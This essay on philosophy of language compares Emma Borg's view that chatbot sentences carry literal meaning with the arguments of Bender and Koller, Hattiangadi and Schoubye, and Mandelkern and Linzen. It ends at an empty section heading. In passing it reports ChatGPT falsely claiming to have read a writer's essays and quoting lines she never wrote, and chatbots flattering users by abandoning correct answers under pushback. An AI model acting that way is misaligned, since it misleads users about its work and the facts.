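# Emma Borg on meaning in large language models, compared with Bender and Koller, Mandelkern and Linzen, and Cappelen and Dever

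## What Borg says about language models and meaning

Emma Borg is a professor at the Institute of Philosophy in London who works on language, the mind and business ethics. In *Minimal Semantics* (2004) and *Pursuing Meaning* (2012), she argued that sentences have literal meanings that depend very little on the occasion of their use. A large language model (LLM) is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, then offer it as a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude.

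Borg holds that the sentences an LLM produces are meaningful because they are well-formed sentences of a language people speak. But she would not treat the LLM itself as a conversational partner whose claims we can accept on trust. People often assume that these two views are incompatible.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, begin with an example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in which a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain and it prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain". The example raises three questions. The first is whether the printed line has standing meaning, which is the meaning its words have in English by convention, whoever produces them. The second is whether the chatbot means anything by printing the line, as a geography teacher would by saying it. This is speaker meaning, which on the usual account,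 due to Paul Grice in 1957, consists in a speaker's intention to affect what an audience thinks, partly by getting the audience to recognise that same intention. The third is whether the user should believe the line.

These questions can have different answers even when no computer is involved. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child with a test at school, but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse carries out a procedure on a patient at four. The doctor didn't mean to ask for this, yet the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. It would be odd to reply that the instructions were an illusion.

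In her University of Reading piece *Can language models like ChatGPT use words meaningfully?*, Borg observes that popular discussion of chatbots tends to confuse the title's question with several others: whether ChatGPT is conscious, whether it believes or intends anything, and whether it understands what it writes. Borg is largely inclined to answer no to these other questions, but those answers don't settle whether ChatGPT uses words meaningfully.

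### Turing's game and Searle's room

Borg approaches the subject through two older thought experiments. Alan Turing proposed the first in 1950. An interrogator questions a hidden respondent and must decide from the answers alone whether it is a computer or a human being. As The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* interprets the test, if interrogators tell computers from humans no better than they would tell men from women by the same method, we have no good reason to deny that the machine was thinking. Turing offered a possible way to detect thinking but did not define it, as *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) points out.

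John Searle replied thirty years later by imagining a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person receives written Chinese, follows the rules, and sends back written Chinese good enough that a Chinese speaker outside thinks another Chinese speaker wrote it. The person in the room still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so a machine could pass Turing's test without understanding anything.

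Borg gave her view of Turing and Searle in an interview in Tartu, Estonia, on 6 November 2024, which Mölder (2025) published as *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*. As she describes the debate, those on Turing's side think we should credit a system with intention, meaning and representation once its behaviour is good enough, while those on Searle's side think something will always be missing, however good the behaviour gets. She thinks that LLMs "absolutely pass Turing tests" and that a person chatting with ChatGPT can find it very hard to shake the impression that they are talking to another thinking being, though she doesn't say the impression is correct. In her view, passing the test makes it urgent to ask whether we should treat LLMs as agents, as systems that mean or represent things, or as beings that deserve moral consideration, but it doesn't answer these questions.

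People persuaded by Turing count each improvement in the models as further evidence of a mind, while those persuaded by Searle expected the improvement and think it irrelevant. Borg's paper "LLMs, Turing tests and Chinese rooms: the prospects for meaning in large language models", published in the journal *Inquiry* in 2025, starts from this deadlock. In the abstract on PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, she calls Turing's and Searle's thought experiments brilliant and observes that debates about LLMs struggle to move beyond them. She proposes looking instead at the particular features that sceptics about LLMs take to ground meaning.

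Naming the feature that LLMs supposedly lack lets us examine the sceptic's argument, whereas saying only that "something is missing" does not. The argument succeeds only if meaning in human language depends on that feature and LLMs lack it.

Sceptics have proposed at least two things that meaning requires and LLMs lack. One is contact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Stevan Harnad's 1990 comparison with a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The comparison is meant to show that symbols must at some point connect with something outside language. Another is communicative intention, a speaker's intention to get something across to an audience. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that LLM outputs have no meaning because intentions and similar attitudes determine what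 an expression means on an occasion, and LLMs have none of the right sort.

Borg's remarks in the interview suggest how she could agree with Searle about the person in the room and still reject that conclusion. Searle's argument concerns whoever or whatever produces the sentences, but the standard Borg applies to LLMs concerns the sentences themselves. The sheets of paper that come out of the room carry well-formed Chinese sentences, which a Chinese speaker can read, find true or false, and act on. By Borg's standard the sheets are meaningful, even though the person inside doesn't understand Chinese. She doesn't say this about the room in the interview, but it follows from what she says there about chatbots.

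### Milk in the fridge

This view rests on a theory of literal meaning that Borg developed long before chatbots worked well. She explains the theory to Mölder with an example from the philosopher Charles Travis. In it, Borg is making tea and asks whether there is any milk. Someone answers, "There is milk in the fridge." She opens the fridge and finds only a small puddle of milk on the bottom shelf. The question is whether the answer was true.

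Travis thinks what the speaker said was false. Borg wanted milk for tea, as both she and the speaker knew, so in that setting the speaker had in effect claimed that there was milk in the fridge fit for tea. Philosophers who reason this way are called contextualists because they hold that context can enrich the content a sentence literally expresses.

Borg agrees with contextualists that the answer was no use in the conversation, but she thinks they are wrong about the sentence. The words "there is milk in the fridge", put together in that order, say that there is milk in the fridge, and there was, so the answer was true. Its failure belongs to pragmatics, the study of what people do with sentences beyond their literal meaning. Borg's view, minimal semantics, is that a sentence has a content that comes just from the meanings of its words and the way they fit together, and that this content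 is truth-evaluable, meaning that it is true or false depending on how the world is.

Borg argues that such minimal contents matter when we ask what somebody is committed to by their words. A speaker who misleads you with a literally true sentence is in a different position from one who has told you something false, and we need the literal content to tell the two apart. She is answering a long-standing objection that minimal contents serve no purpose, because people in conversation track the enriched message (bring me something for my tea) and a theory of communication can apparently leave the bare one out. According to the PhilPeople description of *Minimal Semantics*, she charges her opponents with confusing understanding a language with related skills such as understanding communication.

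Borg developed that distinction for people, but it is clearly useful for LLMs too. If a sentence's literal content depended on a speaker's purposes, it would be hard to see how a text with no ordinary speaker could have any. But if literal content depends on words and grammar, the text can have it before we settle any question about its producer's mind. For example, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means in English that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and since Madrid is the capital, the sentence is true even when an LLM produces it.

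Some cases are harder than the line. Words such as "that", "this", "I" and "today" get part of their meaning from the context in which somebody utters them. Borg's example is "that bottle", said in front of a row of bottles. To know which bottle the phrase refers to, it seems, one has to know which bottle the speaker had in mind. But minimal semantics was supposed to explain literal meaning without appealing to anybody's mental states. In the summary of *Pursuing Meaning*, Borg allows context to affect literal content only where a rule of the language governs the effect. A rule can specify that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but no comparable rule specifies which bottle "that bottle" refers to. She told Mölder that this problem led her to questions about how we know one another's mental states, and from there into the philosophy of mind, but she did not offer him a solution.

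Chatbots often use words like "those". Stone and Stojnić discuss the case of Amanda Guinzburg, a writer who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays. It invited her to "send over those pieces". Any reader takes "those pieces" to stand for Guinzburg's essays. But if only a speaker's intention can attach the phrase to the essays, and ChatGPT has no such intentions, then the phrase stands for nothing and the sentence lacks a complete meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the worry to every expression that can be interpreted in more than one way.

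Stone and Stojnić give an example that helps Borg here, though they do not cite her. A doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor is thinking of Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane and can legitimately say that those were the instructions. If the nurse is right, "she" stood for Jane because of the pointing and the room, even though the doctor meant Mary. Something in the preceding exchange might similarly fix what "those pieces" stands for. The example leaves open whether *rules* could capture how this works, as Borg's theory requires, but it does show that demonstratives depend less directly on intentions than the row of bottles suggests.

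### Meaningful sentences, and nobody who means them

Borg's argument that LLM outputs are meaningful takes up only a few sentences of the interview. She says that LLMs attend to syntax and context and produce appropriate, well-formed sentences. These sentences belong to a recognised, meaningful natural language, so we should treat them as meaningful. The argument needs a reason to think that being a well-formed sentence of English is enough for having content, and minimal semantics supplies one. Borg does not mention the theory at this point in the interview, so the link is an inference.

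The step most open to attack is describing the output as English. An opponent can accept that English sentences have meanings but deny that a chatbot produces English sentences. On this view, it produces strings of letters that look exactly like English sentences, and readers supply the meaning. Borg hints at an answer with the phrase "recognised, meaningful natural language" but doesn't spell it out. Presumably a string is English because it fits a practice that English speakers maintain together, and a machine trained on enormous amounts of their writing produces strings that fit that practice.

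*Meaning* (2025), which Borg wrote with Sarah Fisher for Oxford's Very Short Introductions series, offers a way to classify this answer. Its chapters relate meaning to objects, truth, concepts, thoughts and use. In Conversation: An OUP Podcast (2025) describes Borg and Fisher as looking for the source of word meaning in three places: things in the world, things in the mind, and social practices. A philosopher who thinks that intentions create meaning is looking in the mind. An externalist, who thinks that what words refer to depends partly on facts outside the user's head, can look to the world and to the history of the words. Borg's remark about recognised languages appeals to social practice. Neither the chapter titles nor the podcast's description mentions AI, so the book is not direct evidence of Borg's view of LLMs.

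Borg is much more guarded about what the chatbot itself means. She calls LLMs black boxes because we know that they predict the next word, and that this somehow yields fantastic results, but not what their internal states represent. In the interview she gives no verdict on whether the chatbot itself *means* that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Stone and Stojnić also put that question aside, as harder and perhaps more interesting than the one about the sentence.

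The people who build a simpler machine can count as the speakers of its words. When a display at a railway station announces a delay, engineers have designed it so that particular words go with particular facts about trains, and the words can get their meaning from the engineers' purposes. Stone and Stojnić argue that this fails for chatbots. No designer decided that "those pieces" would be the right phrase for Guinzburg's essays, or paired sentences with facts about Spain. Numerical training on a huge scale produced the behaviour, and the engineers themselves complain that it is hard to analyse. If Borg is right, the sentence the user reads about Madrid is meaningful even though there may be nobody who meant it.

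### Why Borg would not take a chatbot's word

Part of Borg's message about LLMs is for everybody: "Do not trust them." To treat someone as a good conversational partner, she argues, we have to assume that they mostly aim to tell the truth. We can't assume this of an LLM, she says, because its operating aim is to convince, to say what is predictable and likely, which may not be true. She expects programmers to find this problem very hard to fix, since truth is difficult to turn into something a computer can measure.

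Borg doesn't distinguish between aiming to convince people and aiming to say what is likely. The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text would convince anyone. "To convince" better describes the later stage, in which developers tune the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Stone and Stojnić report research from 2024 in which raters often preferred a response that convincingly supported a user's mistake to one that would disappoint the user. Still, both targets overlap heavily with the truth. Most writing about the capital of Spain identifies it as Madrid, and a rater who notices an error will presumably mark the answer down. Developers have also made honesty an explicit goal. The researchers who described this method of training in 2022 wanted models to be "helpful", "honest" and "harmless". Borg's claim is therefore a fair account of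 what training directly rewards, but a less fair account of what developers want. Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT does aim at truth.

Something that lacks an aim can still be reliable. The display at the station does not aim at anything, and passengers are right to rely on it if it has a good record. Borg's argument counts against trusting a chatbot in the way we trust a person we take to be sincere. It leaves open how often a chatbot is right about European capitals, tax law or drug doses, which is a question about its record. Her practical advice, which fits this well enough, is to use and enjoy the systems but to do the checking yourself when the matter is important.

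Borg gave Mölder a further reason for caution when he asked about books written by ChatGPT. She said that it is relatively easy to get such systems to back down. When told that an answer is wrong, they very often reply that the user is absolutely right, and we want more consistency over time from a book. This was a fair description in November 2024. Stone and Stojnić also report that chatbots retreat to inaccurate claims when a user challenges a correct answer, and they count this among the behaviours typical of chatbots in early 2025. The description fits the models of late 2026 less well. They keep to a line of reasoning over much longer stretches of work than their predecessors did, and few would give up an easily checked fact because a user insisted it was wrong. Stone and Stojnić attribute the habit to training on what raters like to hear. Better models may resist that pressure without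 being free of it, and its effects probably show most where the user cares about the answer and the facts are harder to look up.

Borg did not discuss the Madrid sentence with Mölder, but her advice applies to it. The sentence has its ordinary meaning, and it is true. However, the chatbot's output does not give the user the kind of reason to believe it that a sincere friend's statement would. If the answer matters, the user should check an atlas. If the chatbot had printed "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", the English would have been just as good, and the atlas could show the sentence to be false because it too has a literal meaning.

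## Bender and Koller's octopus and the "stochastic parrots" critique

The best-known argument that language models lack meaning comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, before ChatGPT, they object to claims that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understand" language. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, however much text it gets.

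Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the tongue or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to achieve, such as conveying a fact or getting a window opened, and it concerns something outside language. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

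They also define a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning s. This meaning is the same in every context and must be testable for truth against a model of the world. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression whose standing meaning suits it. The listener works out s from the language, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker to reach i. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has one standing meaning, but a teacher can use it to inform a class, and a traveller can use it to tell a friend that they have booked flights to the wrong city. Bender and Koller claim that text alone contains too little information for a system to learn either relation.

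### The octopus

Bender and Koller make their case with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. O then feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

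This works for small talk, since a chatty reply only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to praise such messages, so O sends "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well be satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't help, and would fail the Turing test if the bear didn't eat A before she noticed anything wrong. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the emergency message, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

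The story is meant to show that data and intelligence aren't enough for learning meaning. O is brilliant and can listen for as long as it likes, so if it still doesn't learn what "coconut" means, the reason is that it has no access to the things and intents that the messages are about. In a companion case, a model reads all the well-formed Java code on GitHub without ever seeing what a program does, and somebody then asks it to run one. Bender and Koller admit that this test is unfair because the training left out what the test requires, and say that this is their point. They also cite evidence that Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it.

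None of this contradicts Borg, whose claim is about what sentences mean, not what their producer has learned. "Cool idea, great job!" is praise in English even though O doesn't know it. Bender and Koller nearly say this themselves when they write that A "builds the conventional meaning English associates with O's utterances". Their relation C pairs expressions with standing meanings, regardless of who produced them. Even M pairs an expression with the intents people *can* use it to evoke, whether or not anyone had such an intent on a given occasion. The same is true in the Java case. If a model that has never seen a program run prints a working one, that program still computes what it would if a person had written it.

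In their comment on the story, Bender and Koller deny that O's utterances make sense, and say only that A "can make sense of them". This conflicts with Borg's view, which suggests that A can make sense of the words because they already make sense in English. A has to guess what B intends, but she doesn't have to invent a meaning for "great job".

### Parrots and illusions

Bender developed this idea further with Timnit Gebru and colleagues in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). A stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together based on how probable the combinations are, without regard to what they mean. In a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, Bender, Gebru and colleagues observe that we interpret any text using our own command of language and habitually assume that somebody meant something by it. If the other side of the exchange doesn't mean anything, they say, our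 comprehension of the "implicit meaning" is an illusion.

How far this conflicts with Borg's view depends on what "implicit meaning" covers. Borg can agree that a chatbot's reader may be imagining a message somebody intended to get across, but not that the reader is imagining the literal content of the words. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes model text as having "ersatz fluency and coherence", which suggests that its claim covers literal content too.

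Stone and Stojnić argue that the wider claim makes chatbots harder to criticise. Amanda Guinzburg, the writer who asked ChatGPT about her essays, eventually asked whether it was really reading them. It answered that it was reading "every word", and then quoted lines she had never written. The obvious complaint is that these answers were false, but if the wider claim is right, they had no meaning and so couldn't be false. A sceptic can say instead that the text leads readers to believe something false. This is cumbersome, as Stone and Stojnić say, but coherent, so their argument shows a drawback of the wider claim without refuting it.

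### What happened to the prediction

Bender and Koller expected that a system like O would eventually give itself away, because people keep forming new things to say about a changing world and O would need to memorise infinitely many replies. As a forecast about chatbots, this is now out of date. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pointed out that LLMs often give plausible answers to Bender and Koller's own question about building a coconut catapult. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and increasingly solve competition problems that require step-by-step proofs. They also report failures on altered versions of simple trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal weighs more than a kilogram of feathers,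 though such examples quickly become obsolete.

The success of chatbots doesn't directly refute the argument about learning, because chatbots are no longer much like O. Bender and Koller restricted their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They allowed that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from Java code if its developers built it to recognise unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Chatbots learn from people's ratings as well as from text, and many now take in images and run the code they write, so they could have learned what some words mean even if Bender and Koller are right about O. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, accordingly asks separately about plain LLMs and chatbots trained on feedback.

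Their treatment of machine translation is harder to defend. They considered what would follow if a system trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translations to learn from, came to translate as accurately as systems that had them. They admitted that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested that it might show instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If we treat every success this way, nothing a model does could count against the claim about learning, so O's failure with the bear can't count in favour of it either.

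### Can numbers be about Madrid?

An LLM converts each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates with these vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a vector could be about something in the world, rather than just related to other vectors, without relying on a human interpreter to give it meaning. They call this the vector grounding problem, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem. It is the octopus's problem applied to a model's internal vectors, and they think models can overcome it.

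In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their account, on which an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. First, the state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain. Second, evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. Text can supply the information because the people who write it live in the world and describe it. Further training for factual accuracy can meet the second condition. For example, a state that helps a model name Madrid as the capital of Spain would survive this training partly because Madrid is the capital.

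They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner recount that researchers trained a model only on records of moves, and could then read the position on the board from its internal states. When they altered those states to flip a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. But Othello is a small world with fixed rules, so this doesn't show that ordinary LLMs do the same for Spain. Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that cameras and robot bodies don't guarantee grounding, because a model that receives images still needs a training history that favours states which track what the images show.

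The account is weakest in its appeal to training for accuracy. Human raters reward answers they believe, which aren't always true, as Borg's worry about convincing answers suggests. Training might therefore preserve a state because it tracks raters' beliefs about Spain rather than Spain itself. Raters' beliefs about capital cities match the facts, but the account is most persuasive where training checks the model against something other than human approval. In programming, for example, opinion matters much less because code can be tested.

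Borg does not need a model's internal states to explain why its outputs have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière want the meaning to come from those states. They think the meaning of a photocopy is not a problem, because a human wrote the original, whereas an LLM writes sentences that no human has thought or said. Minimal semantics already covers new sentences, because their words and grammar are enough to give them content, even if the model's vectors turn out to be about nothing.

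### A bat in the window

A sceptic who rejects Borg's claim outright needs an argument about the sentences themselves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* offers one. Its premises are that literal meaning requires certain intentions and other attitudes in whoever produces the words, and that LLMs lack these attitudes. The attitudes needn't be very intellectual. It is enough that a thought about bats explains why somebody says "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate the role of intentions with examples about an imaginary speaker called Sita. They don't test these examples against minimal semantics, but each is worth testing.

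In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, Sita says "Malik is quite tall." Malik is five and stands 130 cm, and the average for his age is 102 to 109 cm (a figure they credit to ChatGPT). He is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being, so they conclude that Sita's intention selects the comparison. A minimalist could treat the case like the milk in the fridge. The sentence means only that Malik is quite tall, and Sita communicates "for his age" in addition. This works less easily than it does for the milk, because it is hard to say what would make Malik quite tall without any comparison. But a sentence can have a content even when we can't easily tell whether it is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make an exception for cases where a chatbot takes the comparison from the user's prompt, as when a user asks whether Malik is tall for his age. That exception covers many cases, since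 chatbots mostly answer questions.

"A bat is stuck in the window" is harder for Borg. English has two words spelled "bat", one for the flying mammal and one for the sports equipment, so two different sentences look alike. Minimal semantics gives each a content but doesn't determine which one is on the screen. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention determines this. Suppose Sita says the sentence because she thinks an animal is stuck in the window, but everyone else can see that it is sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention outweighs even the interpretation her listeners find obvious.

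Stone and Stojnić instead think a speaker utters whichever word their mental vocabulary selects, even if it isn't the word they intended. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false about rats. In Sita's case the word selected and the word intended are the same, so her case fits both theories. The question for an LLM is then whether it selects one "bat" rather than the other.

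Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that it can't, because the letters b, a, t get the same vector whatever they mean. This is true only of the vector the model starts with. Millière and Buckner explain that a transformer, the design behind most LLMs, revises each vector layer by layer based on the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić describe how training pushes the vectors for "racket" one way when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and another way when words like "din" and "banging" are. They cite strong evidence that models distinguish fine-grained word senses like these.

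This undermines one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's illustrations. A user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal that can. They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply. But after the model has processed a conversation about flying mammals, its vector for "bat" should differ from the one it would have in a cricket report. They could answer that the two vectors only reflect which words occur together, and that neither is about animals. That is a serious answer, but it restates the grounding problem, and the ambiguity of "bat" adds nothing to it. Borg still has a difficulty when there is no context. If a chatbot printed the sentence about the window on its own, perhaps nothing would settle which kind of bat it was about.

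The pronoun "she" is the hardest case for Borg. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers take "she" to refer to Maya. If we learn that Sita has poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see that far, "she" can easily refer to Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention could determine which of them "she" refers to.

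Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of language rank the people mentioned, and that a pronoun refers to the highest-ranked person it fits. Their evidence includes this sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers hear a mistake, as though "her" had to refer to Reagan. They still hear it even if the speaker explains that they meant Thatcher, which is odd if intentions determine what pronouns refer to. Borg's theory needs rules like these, but they don't fully solve the case of the glasses. Stone and Stojnić accept that some texts have two possible structures, and that the pronoun refers to something different in each. Something must still determine which structure a chatbot's text has.

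Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so a producer needs attitudes that connect it to the conventions of one of them. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and Sita's intention settles which English she is speaking. But although English would have no conventions if its speakers had no beliefs or intentions, it doesn't follow that every English sentence needs its own intention behind it. Stone and Stojnić draw a comparison with a chess program, whose outputs count as moves in chess although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

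Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the outputs seem meaningful by adapting an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that looks like the sentence about the bat. Sita reads it and thinks of an animal, or perhaps a piece of sports equipment. In effect, she is pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. They call what she attributes to the trail "ersatz meaning", and think that we do the same with chatbots, often to our benefit, because we learn true things that way. But the ant's trail resembles English by luck, and its next trail almost certainly won't, whereas a chatbot repeatedly produces English because its training text was full of it. If that connection matters to whether its outputs have meaning, the ant is a poor model for a chatbot.

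### The Madrid sentence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means nothing when a chatbot prints it, though a user who reads it as if an English speaker had written it may still form a true belief. On Bender and Koller's definitions, the sentence has its standing meaning in English, but a system trained only on text has not learned that meaning, and the user supplies any intent behind the sentence. Borg counts the sentence as both meaningful and true. On whether the sentence itself has meaning, Bender and Koller are therefore closer to Borg than to Hattiangadi and Schoubye.

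This comparison of Borg with Bender and Koller is an inference from their positions, but it fits Millière and Buckner's summary of Borg's 2025 paper. They report that, for Borg, the outputs of LLMs have "type-level" content, which belongs to a sentence as a repeatable item of a language rather than to one person's use of it. The outputs get this content through inherited links to earlier uses of the words and through deference to the community that uses them. Borg denies that LLMs have "original intentionality", roughly the power to have thoughts about things in their own right, which agency or conscious understanding would require. She can therefore accept much of what the sceptics say about the octopus while insisting that its messages are in English.

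## Mandelkern and Linzen on whether models' words refer

Borg starts from sentences that already have a meaning in English, so her argument about chatbots doesn't explain how the word "Madrid" came to stand for a city. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, both at New York University, ask whether a model's words refer, that is, stand for things in the world. They argue that a model's isolation from those things is no reason to think its words don't refer. Their argument draws on externalism, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam defended in the 1970s.

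### Peano, water and elms

Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, a student in a logic class. He has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, according to which Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has said something false about Peano. If a name referred to whoever fit the speaker's beliefs, he would instead have said something true about Gödel.

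Luke might also believe that people in Peano's day called him "Peano", which would pick out the right man if it were true. Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that this is also false, because contemporaries called both men "Georg Kreisel" and the names we use came later. Luke would still refer to Peano. He does believe that "Peano" refers to Peano, but that belief relies on the name already having a bearer.

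Kripke explains this with a chain of uses. Somebody gives a person a name, and other people pick it up and pass it on. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because the chain leads back to Peano, whatever Luke believes.

Putnam made a similar argument about words like "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H2O here and XYZ there, because each community had used it for its own liquid. He also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", what they say is false, so their "beech" must refer to beeches. They defer to experts, meaning they use the word for whatever the experts use it for.

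### From Luke to the model

If ants like Putnam's happened to trace Luke's sentence in the sand, the trail wouldn't be about Peano. Suppose a model learns from the same text that Luke read and prints the same sentence. The model has never met Peano and has no knowledge of him, so a sceptic will group it with the ants, but the same is true of Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano.

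This gives Mandelkern and Linzen an answer to the argument that models receive only form and that form can't determine reference. People have used the words in the training text to refer to things, and that history can settle what the words refer to even for a user who has no access to it. Bender and Koller could accept this. Their octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the octopus never learns what it refers to.

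Whether a model's words refer then depends on whether the model belongs to the community. One reason to think it does is that chatbots use language in ordinary ways. If membership also requires drawing the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, models may meet that requirement too, since connections between words are what they learn best. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that the histories of the words "may suffice" for reference.

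Mandelkern and Linzen end with Izzy, a boy who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most of us would accept that he refers to Peano when he writes about him. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence that LLMs' words refer, because we assume that Izzy has thoughts and wants to be understood.

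### An aardvark called Napoleon

In Kripke's account, a causal chain preserves a name's reference only if each person who receives the name intends to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to my pet aardvark, a causal link runs from the emperor to my use of the name, but I am not referring to him. A model without intentions apparently can't meet this condition.

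Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, an implicit tendency to use words as others do. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, as Luke's case shows, or an explicit thought about one's linguistic community, because small children refer to things without thinking about communities. Luke has this tendency and ants don't, but models are a hard case. We readily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, and a model may learn to represent writers' intentions because doing so helps it predict their words. On the other hand, intending may require consciousness or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open and ask only that critics not demand more of models than of children.

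In *Language Models and Externalism*, Gary Ostertag (2025) accepts that models' words could refer if models had these intentions, or if borrowing a name didn't require deference. He doubts that either is true. He also argues that a word's history is not enough to determine what it refers to. Wherever people have used the word "water" around H2O, they have also used it around oxygen, since every water molecule contains an oxygen atom. So the history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, because they too use the word in the presence of oxygen. Ostertag argues that it doesn't help to count only their use of the word for pure samples in scientific work, because even then they use it differently for a warm bath and for an experiment sensitive to isotopes.

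Ostertag's argument does show that history alone can't fully explain reference. The same problem arises for "Madrid", since a history that leads back to the city also leads back to its oldest streets. But the problem is how people's words came to refer to one thing rather than another. For "water", something settled this long before chatbots existed, perhaps early speakers' interest in the liquid, and it doesn't have to be settled again when a model borrows the word. The oxygen example therefore leaves open whether *borrowing* a word requires an intention, which is what matters for LLMs.

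Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with externalism but think that Mandelkern and Linzen require too little for reference. They argue that a general intention to follow the community wouldn't settle which meaning of "bat" a speaker intends, and that even a slight intention depends on something in the mind. They retell Luke's story with a student, Lucy, who gets a concept of Peano from a web page. This concept combines with her other concepts and explains why she uses the name. If she later called an aardvark "Peano", a second concept would have to explain the new use.

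Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such concepts. A model breaks text into pieces chosen for efficiency, many of which aren't meaningful words, and learns which pieces tend to follow which. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that anything in a language model represents that it is handling language.

An externalist can reply to the point about proteins that we shouldn't expect to learn what a system's words refer to by looking inside it, since nothing in the heads of people on Earth and Twin Earth distinguishes H2O from XYZ. Models can also keep two uses of a name apart, which is part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye use Lucy's two concepts to explain. If a user says she has an aardvark named Napoleon and asks what to feed Napoleon, a chatbot will suggest ants or termites, and it can still discuss the emperor in the next answer. This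 doesn't prove that the chatbot has concepts.

Steffen Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, suggests that models don't need the intention. People are free to change how they use a name, so they need an intention to stay on the chain. Developers build LLMs to continue the uses in the training text, and Koch thinks this design keeps the models on the chain. The aardvark conversation makes this less convincing, because the chatbot took up a new use as soon as the user introduced one. Koch could say that the chatbot joined the user's chain, but this answer doesn't apply when a model makes up a name itself.

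### Names that a model invents

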